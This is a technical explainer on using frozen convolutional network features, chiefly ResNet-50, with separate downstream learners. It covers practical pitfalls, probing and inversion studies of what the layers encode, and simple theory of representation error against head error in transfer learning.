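# Training a separate learner on frozen convolutional features: effects on generalisation and interpretability

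## How a frozen convolutional network feeds a separate learner

A convolutional neural network turns an image into numbers by sliding many small learned filters over it, one layer after another. The classic kind learns from labelled photographs, and its last layer picks one class from a fixed list. After training, an engineer can remove the last layer, freeze the remaining weights, and use the network's output as input for a second, separately trained system. The truncated network is called the backbone, its output is called the frozen features, and the second system is called the downstream learner.

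The practice took hold in 2013 and 2014. In *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, for example, Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014) beat highly tuned recognition systems with a simple classifier on 4,096 frozen features. The approach is appealing because labels are expensive and a pretrained backbone is free to download. Splitting the system in two also affects generalisation, meaning how well the system does on images outside its training set. The downstream learner fits few weights to few labels, but it can use only the features the backbone produces. The split also affects interpretability, meaning how far a person can understand why the system decided as it did. A small component that someone could inspect makes the final decision, but its inputs are thousands of numbers whose meaning nobody chose.

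### From pixels to feature maps

A colour image enters the network as a grid with three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so a 224 by 224 pixel image is 150,528 numbers. ResNet-50 is a good example to follow through the steps. He, Zhang and colleagues designed it for ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes (*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, 2015).

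ResNet-50's first layer has 64 filters, each a block of 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights. To apply a filter at one position, the layer multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. The sum is large where the image patch matches the filter's pattern of light, dark and colour. The filter then moves two pixels along and the layer repeats the calculation. This process is called convolution, and the resulting 112 × 112 grid of activations is the filter's feature map. Each filter uses the same 147 weights at every position, so the layer needs only 9,408 weights, and a filter that detects a pattern in one part of the image can also detect it elsewhere.

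After the convolution, batch normalisation rescales each map to a standard average and spread, which causes problems discussed below. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces every negative number with zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of convolutions would amount to a single linear operation, however many layers it had.

The next layer treats the 64 maps as an image with 64 colours. Its filters therefore respond to combinations of first-layer patterns, and each of its activations depends on a larger patch of the original photograph. The network also sometimes shrinks the grid, either by moving the filters in bigger steps or by pooling, which replaces a neighbourhood of activations with their maximum or average. The usual reason for pooling, given in *Towards Better Exploiting Convolutional Neural Networks for Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (Nogueira, Penatti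 and dos Santos, 2016), is that the output stays the same when a feature in the image shifts or turns slightly. ResNet-50's convolutional part ends with 2,048 maps of 7 by 7 positions each. A last pooling step averages each map over its 49 positions, leaving 2,048 numbers for the whole image.

ResNet-50's layers come in blocks of three, and each block adds its input x to the result of its layers, F(x), so that the output is F(x) + x. He and colleagues introduced these shortcuts because very deep networks trained badly without them. On ImageNet, a plain 34-layer network had a higher error rate than a plain 18-layer one (28.5% against 27.9%), while a 34-layer network with shortcuts reached 25.0%. Because the shortcut carries information around the layers inside a block, activations from the middle of a block do not include everything the later layers receive, so it is cleaner to cut the network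 between blocks.

### One loss for all the layers

In the original network, the 2,048 pooled numbers go to a fully connected layer, which computes 1,000 weighted sums of them, one score per class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials.

Some notation will make the rest easier to state. Let x be the image and f_1, …, f_L the successive layers below the classifier, where a "layer" may be a whole block or the pooling step. Then

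r_0(x) = x, and r_l(x) = f_l(r_{l−1}(x)) for l = 1, …, L.

So r_l(x) is the representation at layer l, the full set of activations there, and r_L(x) is the output of the penultimate layer. The original network ends with

p(x) = softmax(W r_L(x) + b),

where W is a table of weights with one row per class and b holds one constant per class. A system with a downstream learner g replaces that ending and computes g(r_l(x)), for whichever layer l the engineer picks. The penultimate layer is the usual pick, though not always the best one.

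Supervised training adjusts all the weights to reduce one quantity, the loss. For an image with correct class y the loss is −log p_y(x), which is near zero when the network gives the correct class a probability near one and grows without limit as that probability falls. To find out how each weight affects the loss, the training program works backwards. At the penultimate layer the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, is

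Wᵀ(p(x) − e_y),

where e_y is a list of zeros with a single one at the correct class. The chain rule of calculus then carries this gradient down through f_L, f_{L−1} and so on to the first filter, and every weight takes a small step against its own gradient. Nobody sets a target for the middle layers. If a filter in the first layer comes to respond to edges, that is because responding to edges lowered the loss many layers further up.

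The final classifier is of little use for a new task because each row of W belongs to one class. The row for goldfish doesn't help grade skin lesions, and there is no row for melanoma. The weights in the layers below the classifier don't belong to particular classes, so those layers can run on any image and pass their output to anything that accepts a list of numbers.

The lower layers depend on the labels, because every gradient that reached them during training came through W and the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Training therefore favoured only features that helped to tell those classes apart. The layers can still be detached and reused, but whether reuse works depends on how much of what the new task needs is in r_l(x).

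### Which weights receive gradients

A frozen backbone computes r_l(x) with its pretrained weights fixed, so any gradients update only the downstream learner. If that learner is a small layer attached directly to the backbone, it is called a head. Learners such as random forests are trained without gradients.

Fine-tuning also starts with a pretrained backbone and a new head, but lets the gradients continue into the pretrained weights, either all of them or only those in the upper layers. Chollet (2020), in *Transfer learning & fine-tuning*, a guide to the software library Keras, recommends training the head on the frozen backbone until it stops improving, then unfreezing the backbone and continuing at a very low learning rate, which keeps each step small. The head comes first because its weights start out random, so the gradient Wᵀ(p(x) − e_y) at first points in a direction that depends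 more on those weights than on the images, and large steps in that direction damage the pretrained filters. Chilamkurthy (2017), in *Transfer Learning for Computer Vision Tutorial*, instead trains a new head and all the pretrained weights together from the first step.

In end-to-end training, every layer learns the target task from a single loss. The weights may start out random, which is called training from scratch, or pretrained, in which case end-to-end training is the same as fine-tuning the whole network. When the backbone is frozen, errors on the target task cannot correct its filters. If the backbone maps two kinds of lesion to the same features, no amount of training will let the learner g distinguish them.

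Fine-tuning can also come before frozen feature extraction. Nogueira and colleagues fine-tuned networks on aerial photographs, then removed the classifier and trained a separate one on the adapted features. Such features are frozen while the final learner trains, but they are no longer independent of the task. Before comparing results across papers, it is worth checking whether the features were fine-tuned on the task.

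### ResNet-50 in numbers

The *resnet50* page in the documentation for PyTorch, another widely used software library, lists 25,557,032 parameters for the network. The 1,000-class layer has 2,049,000 of these (2,048 × 1,000 weights plus 1,000 constants), so removing it leaves a backbone of 23,508,032 parameters. This takes only a small edit because PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet* runs the network as a chain of calls, with the classifier last.

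Suppose the new task has ten classes and 1,000 labelled images. A linear head has 2,048 × 10 + 10 = 20,490 weights to train. Fine-tuning the whole network on the same images would adjust 23,528,522 weights, more than a thousand times as many.

The saving in computation is larger still. One pass through ResNet-50 takes about 4.09 billion operations per image, whereas the head needs some 20,000 multiplications. Because the backbone is frozen, its output for a given image is always the same, so each image needs only one pass. At four bytes per number, 2,048 features take 8,192 bytes, so the features of all 1,000 images fit in about 8 MB. With these features saved, an engineer can train a hundred different heads on a laptop without running the backbone again.

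Chollet points out that storing features this way rules out fresh data augmentation, which means randomly flipping, cropping or rotating the training images in every round so that the learner never gets exactly the same image twice. Augmentation matters a good deal with small datasets. One can store the features of several altered copies of each image (ten copies would still take only about 80 MB), or run the images through the frozen backbone again in every round. Chilamkurthy does the latter in a tutorial, and estimates that on a CPU it takes about half as long as fine-tuning because it skips most of the backward computation.

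All of these figures assume the pooled output. If the engineer takes an earlier layer and keeps the whole grid, the input to the downstream learner grows quickly. The grid sizes below come from He and colleagues, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Output of ResNet-50 | Grid × maps | Numbers per image | Storage for 1,000 images | Weights in a ten-class linear head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
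| Stage conv2_x | 56 × 56 × 256 | 802,816 | 3.2 GB | 8,028,170 |
| Stage conv3_x | 28 × 28 × 512 | 401,408 | 1.6 GB | 4,014,090 |
| Stage conv4_x | 14 × 14 × 1,024 | 200,704 | 803 MB | 2,007,050 |
| Stage conv5_x | 7 × 7 × 2,048 | 100,352 | 401 MB | 1,003,530 |
| After average pooling | 2,048 | 2,048 | 8 MB | 20,490 |

The conv4_x stage, well past the middle of the network, outputs 98 times as many numbers as the pooled output, and more than the input image contains. A linear head on it has two million weights to fit to 1,000 labels, so it can easily memorise them. The common remedy is to average conv4_x over its grid as well, which reduces it to 1,024 numbers.

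But averaging discards information. A feature map with an activation of 49 at one position and 0 at the other 48 has the same average as a map with an activation of 1 everywhere. The downstream learner therefore cannot distinguish a strong response at one position from a faint one across the whole image, or determine where the response occurred. Averaging also removes information about whether responses in different maps occurred at the same position. If one map responds to wheels and another to the colour red, the averages show that the image contains both, but not whether the wheel is red.

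A linear head takes a weighted sum of the averaged features, which equals the average of the weighted sums at each position. Its score for a class is therefore the same as if the head were applied separately at each of the 49 positions and the 49 scores were averaged. It cannot detect an arrangement of parts unless the activations at individual positions already encode it.

### Kinds of downstream learner

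Different learners need different things from the features, and a set of features that suits one can fail another.

A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the features for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. It works if flat boundaries in the feature space can separate the classes. It cannot make the effect of one feature depend on another, so the backbone must already have computed any such combinations the task needs. Researchers also use linear classifiers, called linear probes in this role, to test what information a layer holds. If a probe performs well, the layer holds the information in a form that a very simple learner can use.

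The linear support vector machine, or SVM, also draws a flat boundary, but chooses the one with the widest margin between two classes, so the training images closest to the boundary determine where it runs. Separating more than two classes requires training either a machine for each class against all the rest, or a machine for every pair of classes. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of classes. Athiwaratkun and Kang (2015), in *Feature Representation In Convolutional Neural Networks*, used 121 classes of plankton, which form 7,260 pairs, while ImageNet's 1,000 classes form 499,500.

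A random forest is a large set of decision trees that vote. Each tree applies a series of tests to single features, such as whether feature 12 exceeds 0.3, so a forest can use combinations of features that a linear classifier cannot. However, it needs individual features to be informative on their own. Rotating the feature space would mix the 2,048 numbers. A linear classifier could adjust its weights to compensate and do as well as before, but a forest would have to approximate each slanted boundary with many single-feature splits.

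Athiwaratkun and Kang trained small networks on 25,000 plankton images, froze them, and trained forests and SVMs on the activations for the same task. Their first network classified 52.6% of the test images correctly, and the best separate learner on its features reached 63.9%. They suspected that the network's own top layers had overfitted. The result from a differently built network is consistent with this. It was trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training to discourage memorising, and reached 64.1% on its own. A forest on its last-layer features reached 65.5%, a lead of about 56 images in a test set of 3,800. On the same features, the one-against-the-rest SVM reached 65.4% and the pairwise SVM only 57.2%. Most of the first gap therefore probably reflects a poor original classifier, and a badly chosen separate learner can lower accuracy by more than a well-chosen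 one raises it.

Nearest-neighbour methods need hardly any training. They store the features of the labelled images and label a new image according to the stored features closest to its own. Their accuracy depends on how well distance in the feature space matches similarity in the task. Plain distance counts all 2,048 features in full, including those irrelevant to the task, whereas a linear classifier can set the weights of irrelevant features to zero. Finding the closest images without using labels is image retrieval, and Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues used distance between features to do this.

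An object detector has to draw a box around each object as well as name it, so it takes feature maps with their spatial grid intact. These maps often come from several layers, because a small object may cover less than one cell of a 7 by 7 grid.

A policy, the part of a robot or game-playing system that chooses actions, also needs information about position, and often about distances, angles and speeds. ImageNet training did little directly to make the backbone keep this information, since a dog on the left and a dog on the right carry the same label. A single image does not show speed, so a policy usually needs features from several successive frames. Unlike a classifier's outputs, a policy's actions determine which images come next, so a small error in the features can lead it to situations that its training never covered.

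### Practical traps

Most of what goes wrong in frozen use produces no error message. The system runs, and is merely worse than it should be.

The backbone needs its input in the same format as its training data. For ResNet-50, PyTorch's preprocessing resizes the image, crops the central 224 by 224 pixels, scales the values to between 0 and 1, subtracts a fixed average for each colour (0.485 for red) and divides by a fixed spread (0.229 for red). A red value of 255 therefore becomes about 2.25. Xception, the network in Chollet's guide, takes values from −1 to 1, so the same red value becomes 1. Feeding ResNet-50 the raw 255 gives its first layer a number about a hundred times too large, but the layer still computes features from it.

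Two networks with the same name can produce different features. PyTorch offers two sets of ResNet-50 weights from two training recipes, with ImageNet accuracies of 76.1% and 80.9%. One set uses images resized to 256 pixels before the crop, and the other uses images resized to 232. A downstream learner trained on features from one set will not work on features from the other.

Some learners work better if the features are rescaled first. ResNet-50's pooled features are averages of ReLU outputs, so they are never negative, but their ranges can differ. If one feature varies between 0 and 10 and another between 0 and 0.1, the first almost entirely determines the distance between two images, even if it is irrelevant to the task. This affects nearest-neighbour classifiers most. It also affects SVMs and linear classifiers when their training penalises large weights, as it usually does, because a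 feature with a small range needs a large weight to influence the prediction. Decision forests are unaffected because they split on thresholds, which work equally well at any scale. The usual solution is to subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation, both computed from the training images alone, or to rescale each image's feature vector to length one.

The least obvious trap is in batch normalisation. For each map the operation computes

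γ × (activation − mean) / √(variance + ε) + β,

where γ and β are ordinary learned weights and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. During training the mean and variance come from the current batch of images, and the layer also keeps running averages of them for later use. Those running averages are not weights and receive no gradients. ResNet-50 has 53,120 of them, on top of its 25.6 million weights. As PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.batchnorm* shows, the layer updates them whenever the network is in training mode, with each new value made up of 90% of the old one and 10% of the current batch's. Switching off the gradients does nothing to stop this.

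Under the heading "ConvNet as fixed feature extractor", Chilamkurthy's tutorial freezes every pretrained weight of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and trains a new head to tell ants from bees. It puts the whole model into training mode, so the batch-normalisation statistics keep changing even though the weights are frozen. With about 240 training images in batches of four, each of the 25 rounds of training makes about 60 updates. Each update keeps 90% of the old statistics, so only about 0.2% of the ImageNet values remain after the first round. During training, each image's features also depend on the other three images in its batch. The head still reached 94.8% accuracy on about 150 validation images, but this was an easy test because the ant and bee images are a small subset of ImageNet. A larger shift between the old images and the new would move the statistics further, and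 features stored in advance would no longer match what the network computes.

The fix in PyTorch is to put the backbone into evaluation mode as well as switching off its gradients. PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* notes that the two settings are independent and that people confuse them. In Keras, freezing a batch-normalisation layer also stops its statistics from updating. Unfreezing the network for fine-tuning lets them update again, which can wreck what the network has learned, so Chollet advises keeping these layers in inference mode even then. Code ported between the two libraries can therefore behave differently even though it appears to freeze the same weights. A quick check is to run one image through the backbone before and after training the head, and see whether the features are identical.

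## What information the convolutional layers carry

A downstream learner can use only the information that the frozen layers pass on. Researchers have studied this information by training small classifiers on each layer's activations, reconstructing photographs from those activations, comparing single feature maps with labelled objects, and testing networks on images whose shape and texture suggest different categories. In deeper layers, categories are easier to identify from the activations, but fine detail fades. The late layers also keep much information that the training labels did not require.

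### Depth adds no information

Each layer computes its output only from the previous layer's output, so no later layer can recover a distinction that an earlier one loses.

Information theory has a general form of this, called the data processing inequality. If one step produces Y from X, and the next produces Z from Y alone, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The same bound holds for any fact about the image, such as whether it shows a melanoma. The pixels contain at least as much information about that as the first block of ResNet-50, and the first block contains at least as much as the penultimate layer.

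Later layers are useful anyway, because information can be present in a form that is hard to use. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) illustrates this with a photograph of a lion next to a printout of its raw data. The printout contains more information, but a person can quickly recognise the lion only in the photograph. Whether a picture contains a lion is at most one bit of information, which is already in the pixels. The layers convert the image into a form from which a linear classifier can extract that bit.

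### Categories become easier to read

Alain and Bengio measured this conversion by training a linear probe, a softmax classifier, on each layer's frozen activations to predict the network's original classes. They blocked the probe's gradients from reaching the network so that training the probe would not change it. On a pretrained ResNet-50, they pooled each feature map over its grid and probed the output of all 16 blocks. A probe on the input image was wrong 99% of the time, and the error then fell as follows:

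| Stage of ResNet-50 | Features after pooling | Probe error after the stage's first block | Probe error after its last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2_x | 256 | 94% | 88% |
| conv3_x | 512 | 87% | 76% |
| conv4_x | 1,024 | 77% | 51% |
| conv5_x | 2,048 | 41% | 31% |

The error fell at every block except the first of conv4_x, where it rose by one point. Some of the improvement may come from the growing number of features, which can help a linear classifier separate the classes. But within conv4_x the number of features stays at 1,024, and the error still drops by 26 points. Pooling also puts the early layers at a disadvantage, because much of their information is in the positions of responses on a large grid. The table therefore shows how well a linear probe can distinguish the classes using pooled features, and a probe on the full grid of an early layer might have a lower error.

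Such steady progress is surprising because training sets no target for the middle layers. Alain and Bengio describe the separation there as a by-product. Some of it does not depend on training. They also probed an untrained network for handwritten digits, a small one with random weights, and the probe's error still fell from 8% to 2% across the layers, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. Random filters followed by a ReLU produce new nonlinear combinations of the pixels, and some of these happen to help separate the digits. A probe's accuracy on a trained network is therefore hard to judge without the same probe's accuracy on an untrained copy.

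### What a reconstruction recovers

Probes for the original classes test only for information about those classes. Feature inversion gives a broader view of what a layer keeps by trying to reconstruct the input image from the layer's activations.

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, treated this as a search. Write Φ(x) for the activations that image x produces at the layer under study, and x₀ for the original photograph. They looked for the image x that minimises

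‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² + λR(x),

where R(x) is a penalty on unnatural pictures, such as those with violent jumps between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The search starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels by gradient descent, while the network's weights stay fixed. The network was a close copy of AlexNet, an influential 2012 design with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones.

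Reconstructions from every convolutional layer were recognisable as the original photograph, although they became fuzzier with depth. Reconstructions from the fully connected layers contained similar parts to the original, but arranged differently. A photograph of a flamingo, for example, produced several copies of the bird or its parts at different positions and sizes. The network's late activations are nearly the same for all these pictures, even though their layouts differ.

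Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to predict an image from its AlexNet features. Because they trained it to minimise squared pixel error, its ideal output is the average of all the natural images that could have produced those features. Properties that the features determine are the same in all these images, so they show up in the average, while properties the features leave open are blurred.

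These reconstructions also gradually lost fine detail through the convolutional layers, and their error roughly doubled between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one. But colour and the rough position of objects were still recoverable from the 1,000 class scores, whereas Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from late layers lost both.

The two findings are compatible if the late layers encode colour and position in small differences between activations. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search ends with an image whose features only approximately match the original's. In the fully connected layers, the remaining mismatch was about 9% to 19% of the average distance between two images' features, which is large enough to allow a change of colour. A test by Dosovitskiy and Brox also supports this explanation. They deleted the five largest class scores before reconstructing the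 image, and the reconstruction was hardly worse, so most of the information was in the small scores of the remaining classes.

A trained decoder can also add information that the features lack. When Dosovitskiy and Brox inverted older, hand-designed features computed from greyscale images, their decoder often coloured grass and sky correctly from what it had learned about photographs. Natural-looking colour in a reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the features contain colour. They found better evidence by recolouring a photograph of a red apple green and blue. A decoder could recover the altered colours from the class scores, and it would be unlikely to produce a blue apple if it relied only on what it had learned about photographs.

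They also checked whether the late layers lose detail because they are too small to hold it. To do this, they trained AlexNet's own weights for reconstruction. The image could then be reconstructed almost perfectly from the fifth convolutional layer, and much better than before from the fully connected layers. The late layers could therefore hold much of the missing detail, but training for classification had removed it.

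The results on position may not fully apply to ResNet-50. AlexNet's first fully connected layer has a separate weight for every position on the grid, so it can preserve information about where a response occurred. ResNet-50's average pooling discards that information, so position can affect the pooled features only by changing which maps respond or how strongly.

### Single filters and named concepts

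A layer can contain information about wheels or faces without having any one filter that responds to them. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested how often single filters, which they call units, match things that people have names for. They combined several collections of images in which people had labelled colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit they found the threshold that only its strongest 0.5% of activations exceeded. They then enlarged its feature map to the size of the image, marked the region above the threshold, and compared this region with the labelled region for each concept:

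IoU = (area in both regions) / (area in at least one of them).

IoU stands for intersection over union. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeded 0.04. Two regions of equal size pass when they share only 8% of their area, but the marked regions are small by design, which limits how high a unit can score. If cars cover 5% of the pixels and a unit's region covers 0.5%, the unit can score at most 0.1 for cars, even if it never responds to anything else.

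In AlexNet, colours and textures dominated the first two layers, and most detectors for objects and parts appeared in the fifth. Bau and colleagues asked people whether each unit's automatic label fitted the image patches that activated it most, using only units that people could interpret consistently. The raters accepted 71% of the labels in the fifth layer and 37% in the first.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied a similar method to VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, after training it to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of part, compared with 28 kinds of object and 25 kinds of part two layers earlier.

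The 2017 study also tested whether individual units match concepts better than arbitrary directions in the feature space do. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the feature space of AlexNet's fifth layer, replacing each of its 256 units with a mixture of all of them. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. A linear head can fully compensate for the rotation by adjusting its weights, but a person interpreting single features would find far fewer that match a concept.

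Convolutional layers with units that match concepts tend to have useful features. Bau and colleagues trained linear SVMs to recognise human actions from the frozen features of several networks' last convolutional layers. Networks with more kinds of object detector generally did better. However, the best was a 152-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, which had fewer kinds of object detector than the same design trained on scenes. Bau and colleagues suggest that it also matters whether the detected concepts suit the new task.

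### Texture, shape and colour

A unit that matches "dog" may respond to the outline of a dog or only to its fur. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated shape from texture by giving the picture of one object the surface texture of another. A standard ResNet-50 classified a cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant with 64% confidence. People mostly classify such images by shape. The same architecture learned to rely on shape when trained on ImageNet photographs with altered styles, so convolution itself does not force a network to rely on texture.

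In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) traced much of this texture bias to ordinary training choices. They tested networks on images whose shape and texture conflict, and defined shape bias as the percentage of correct shape or texture choices that went by shape. A standard ResNet-50 scored 19.5%. Part of the cause was random cropping, a common form of augmentation that can keep as little as 8% of a photograph. A crop that small often shows a texture, such as fur, without the object's outline. Cropping only from the centre raised the score to 28.4%. Larger random crops, combined with colour distortion, blur, noise and longer training, raised it to 62.2%, though accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) changes the architecture by spacing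 out the positions that max-pooling compares.

All these scores measure the network's final decisions, which a downstream learner does not use. Hermann and colleagues found that the later layers contain more decodable information about shape than those decisions reflect. A new classifier trained on the same frozen features may therefore be able to rely on shape more than the original did, if shape helps predict its training labels.

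Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, examined how a network's layers represent visual properties that do or don't predict the label. They generated images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, and trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify them by one of the three properties. They froze the networks and trained linear probes to decode all three from the upper layers. Even in the untrained networks, the probes decoded all three well above chance, colour most easily and texture least. Training a network to classify by one property made that property easier to decode, unless probe accuracy was already at ceiling. The other two became harder to decode than in the untrained network, but stayed above chance.

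When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, training left AlexNet's layers with near-perfect information about colour but made shape harder to decode in some layers than it had been before training. When shape and texture both predicted the label, shape was easier to decode after training. In both cases, the property that was easier to decode before training remained so afterwards. In ImageNet networks, by contrast, texture usually dominates shape, which is further evidence that the outcome depends on the training images. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) extends this work with similar images.

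These results are a reason for caution when choosing a backbone. Hermann and Lampinen point out that pretraining may suppress a property that a later task needs, even if that property predicted the original labels well.

### Why unneeded information survives

A classifier could in principle discard everything except the class. Several things keep this from happening in practice.

Much of the information is present from the start, since untrained layers already pass on shape, texture and colour. The loss contains no term that rewards discarding this information. ResNet-50's classifier, for example, turns 2,048 features into 1,000 scores, so the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting any score. The gradient at the penultimate layer, Wᵀ(p(x) − e_y), has no component in those directions, so it does not remove information that lies there. Other parts of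 training can still reduce it. With very long training, for instance, the late features of each class can draw together towards a single point, which is known as neural collapse.

A network can also learn to detect a property that isn't one of its labels, when doing so helps it predict those labels. The scene network that Bau and colleagues studied in 2020 had no "airplane" class, but it had to recognise airfields, hangars and runways, and one of its units came to respond to airplanes. With a simple threshold, that unit alone separated ImageNet's airplane photographs from its other photographs with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

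The most recent measurements of unneeded information come from vision-language models, which are transformers rather than convolutional networks. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed three of these models computer-generated scenes and asked whether each scene contained a particular object. Linear probes on the models' internal activations recovered the object's colour, size and material almost perfectly, whether or not the question had mentioned them. The probes did as well on the colours and number of the background objects, but the object's position on a three-by-three grid was harder to recover.

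The researchers also probed the scores that the models give to possible answers. The scores for "yes" and "no" mainly contained information that affected the answer, such as how much noise had been added to the image. A longer list of scores, which included unlikely words, revealed properties of the object that the question did not mention. This resembles the recoloured apple, where most of the information was in the scores of rejected classes. The comparison with convolutional classifiers is loose, however, because a vision-language model must answer many different questions about an image, so its training rewards keeping far more information than training on a fixed list of classes would.

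### What a successful probe proves

Much of this evidence depends on probes, and it is easy to read too much into their results. The data processing inequality implies that any information a probe can read from a late layer is also present in every earlier layer and in the pixels, where a powerful enough probe could find it. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, note that neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina". Identifying objects from activity in the retina does not show that the retina recognises objects, because the decoder may be doing the recognising. In the extreme case, a whole ResNet-50 used as a probe on the pixels would classify ImageNet photographs well, but its accuracy would come from the probe's own computation.

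A linear probe largely avoids this problem because it is so simple, but its failures are harder to interpret. The next layer of a real network applies nonlinear steps and might use information that a linear probe misses. Ivanova and colleagues therefore argue that the choice of probe should depend on the question. A powerful probe is appropriate for testing whether information is present at all, and a limited one for testing whether it is easy to use. For frozen features, the planned downstream learner is a natural guide, since a linear probe shows what a linear head could do, whereas a random forest might extract more.

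Even a simple probe can succeed for the wrong reason. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of probing in language models, describes a check called a control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. The researcher trains the same probe on random labels and computes

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

In the original version every word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply this beyond single words. For images, one option would be to randomise by class. If a probe separates photographs of aquatic animals from those of land animals, the control would divide the same species into two random groups. If the probe does almost as well on the random groups, it may have memorised which species belongs to which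 group, so its success on the habitat task is poor evidence that the layer represents habitat.

Another approach is to measure both how accurate a probe is and how complex it has to be. If a very simple probe can detect a property, that is more informative about the layer than if only a large network can.

None of these checks shows that the original network uses the property. Belinkov describes experiments in which probes sometimes recovered a property from a model trained on data where that property could not help with the task. To find out whether a network uses some information, one has to change that information inside the network and see whether the output changes.

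In a 2020 study, Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of the scene network by how much each mattered for recognising ski resorts, then switched off the highest-ranked ones. The top four responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The intact network distinguished ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4% accuracy. Switching off those four units reduced this to 64.0%, and switching off the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy over all 365 scene types fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. With only the top 20 units left on, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) had found a similar pattern when removing one unit, which lowered overall accuracy by just 0.2 points but harmed some classes more than others. Average accuracy can therefore hide how much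 a particular decision depends on a few units.

Information often spreads across many units, and then switching off one at a time may reveal little. Amnesic probing removes a direction in the feature space instead. If h is a layer's vector of activations and w is the direction that a linear probe uses to read a property, the modified activations are

h̃ = h − (hᵀw / ‖w‖²) w.

The probe now gives every image the same score, because h̃ has no component along w. If the network's performance drops, it probably used the removed information. A related method, activation patching, copies the component along w from the activations for an image with the property into those for an image without it, and tests whether the output shifts accordingly.

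These tests have given mixed results. In one set of experiments that Belinkov reviews, removing properties that probes could read accurately sometimes did little harm to a language model's predictions. In another, researchers improved a model's handling of grammar by using a probe to correct its activations. Unchanged performance is also ambiguous. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, and that removing one property can damage others. They accept probes as evidence that information is present and as a source of hypotheses, but call for a causal test before anyone claims that a model uses that information.

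Part of this problem disappears with frozen features, because the downstream learner replaces the original classifier. Whether the old network used a property doesn't matter, as long as the new learner can extract it. The causal question still matters for explaining how the new system makes its decisions. For example, a probe might show that skin tone can be predicted from the features that feed a lesion classifier. Finding out whether the classifier relies on skin tone would require changing that part of the features and seeing whether the diagnosis changes.

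## Theory of learning on a fixed representation

Freezing the backbone reduces the number of labels the downstream learner needs but limits how well it can perform. Theorists have quantified both effects for simplified networks, most of them linear. They have also used similar models to explain why fine-tuning sometimes damages good features, even though it could in principle leave them unchanged.

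### Two kinds of error

Let R(f) be the average loss of a predictor f on new images, and f* the best possible predictor. For frozen features r(x), let ĝ be the head that training finds from n labelled images, and g* the best head of the same kind, which unlimited labels would give. The excess loss of the whole system is then

R(ĝ ∘ r) − R(f*) = [R(g* ∘ r) − R(f*)] + [R(ĝ ∘ r) − R(g* ∘ r)],

where ĝ ∘ r means the head ĝ running on the features r. The first bracket is the representation error, which is what this kind of head cannot express with these features. It covers information that the backbone has lost and, for a linear head, information that is present in a form no weighted sum can extract. The second bracket is the head error, which comes from having only n labels and shrinks as n grows.

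For linear regression with k features and n well above k, the head error is roughly σ²k/n, where σ² is the variance of the label noise. ResNet-50's pooled output has 2,048 numbers and its input has 150,528, so a linear model on the pixels would need over 70 times as many labels to reach the same head error.

Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2024), in *Features are fate*, calculated both errors exactly for a deep linear network, which has many layers but no nonlinear steps. In their model the correct answer is a weighted sum of the inputs, both in the source task used for pretraining and in the new target task. If θ is the angle between the two lists of weights, a linear head trained on n target examples has an expected error of

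sin²θ + (σ² + sin²θ)/(n − 2).

The representation error is sin²θ, and the rest of the error is the head error. The head error also contains sin²θ because whatever the features do not capture acts as extra noise while the head trains.

Suppose θ is 30°, the noise σ is 0.2 and there are 500 inputs. Always answering zero would give an error of 1. With 100 target examples, the frozen features give an error of 0.25, and a network trained from scratch gives 0.81 by the same paper's formula. With 1,000 examples, the frozen features still give 0.25, but training from scratch gives 0.04. Pretraining therefore helps when labels are scarce. The harm it does when they are plentiful is known as negative transfer.

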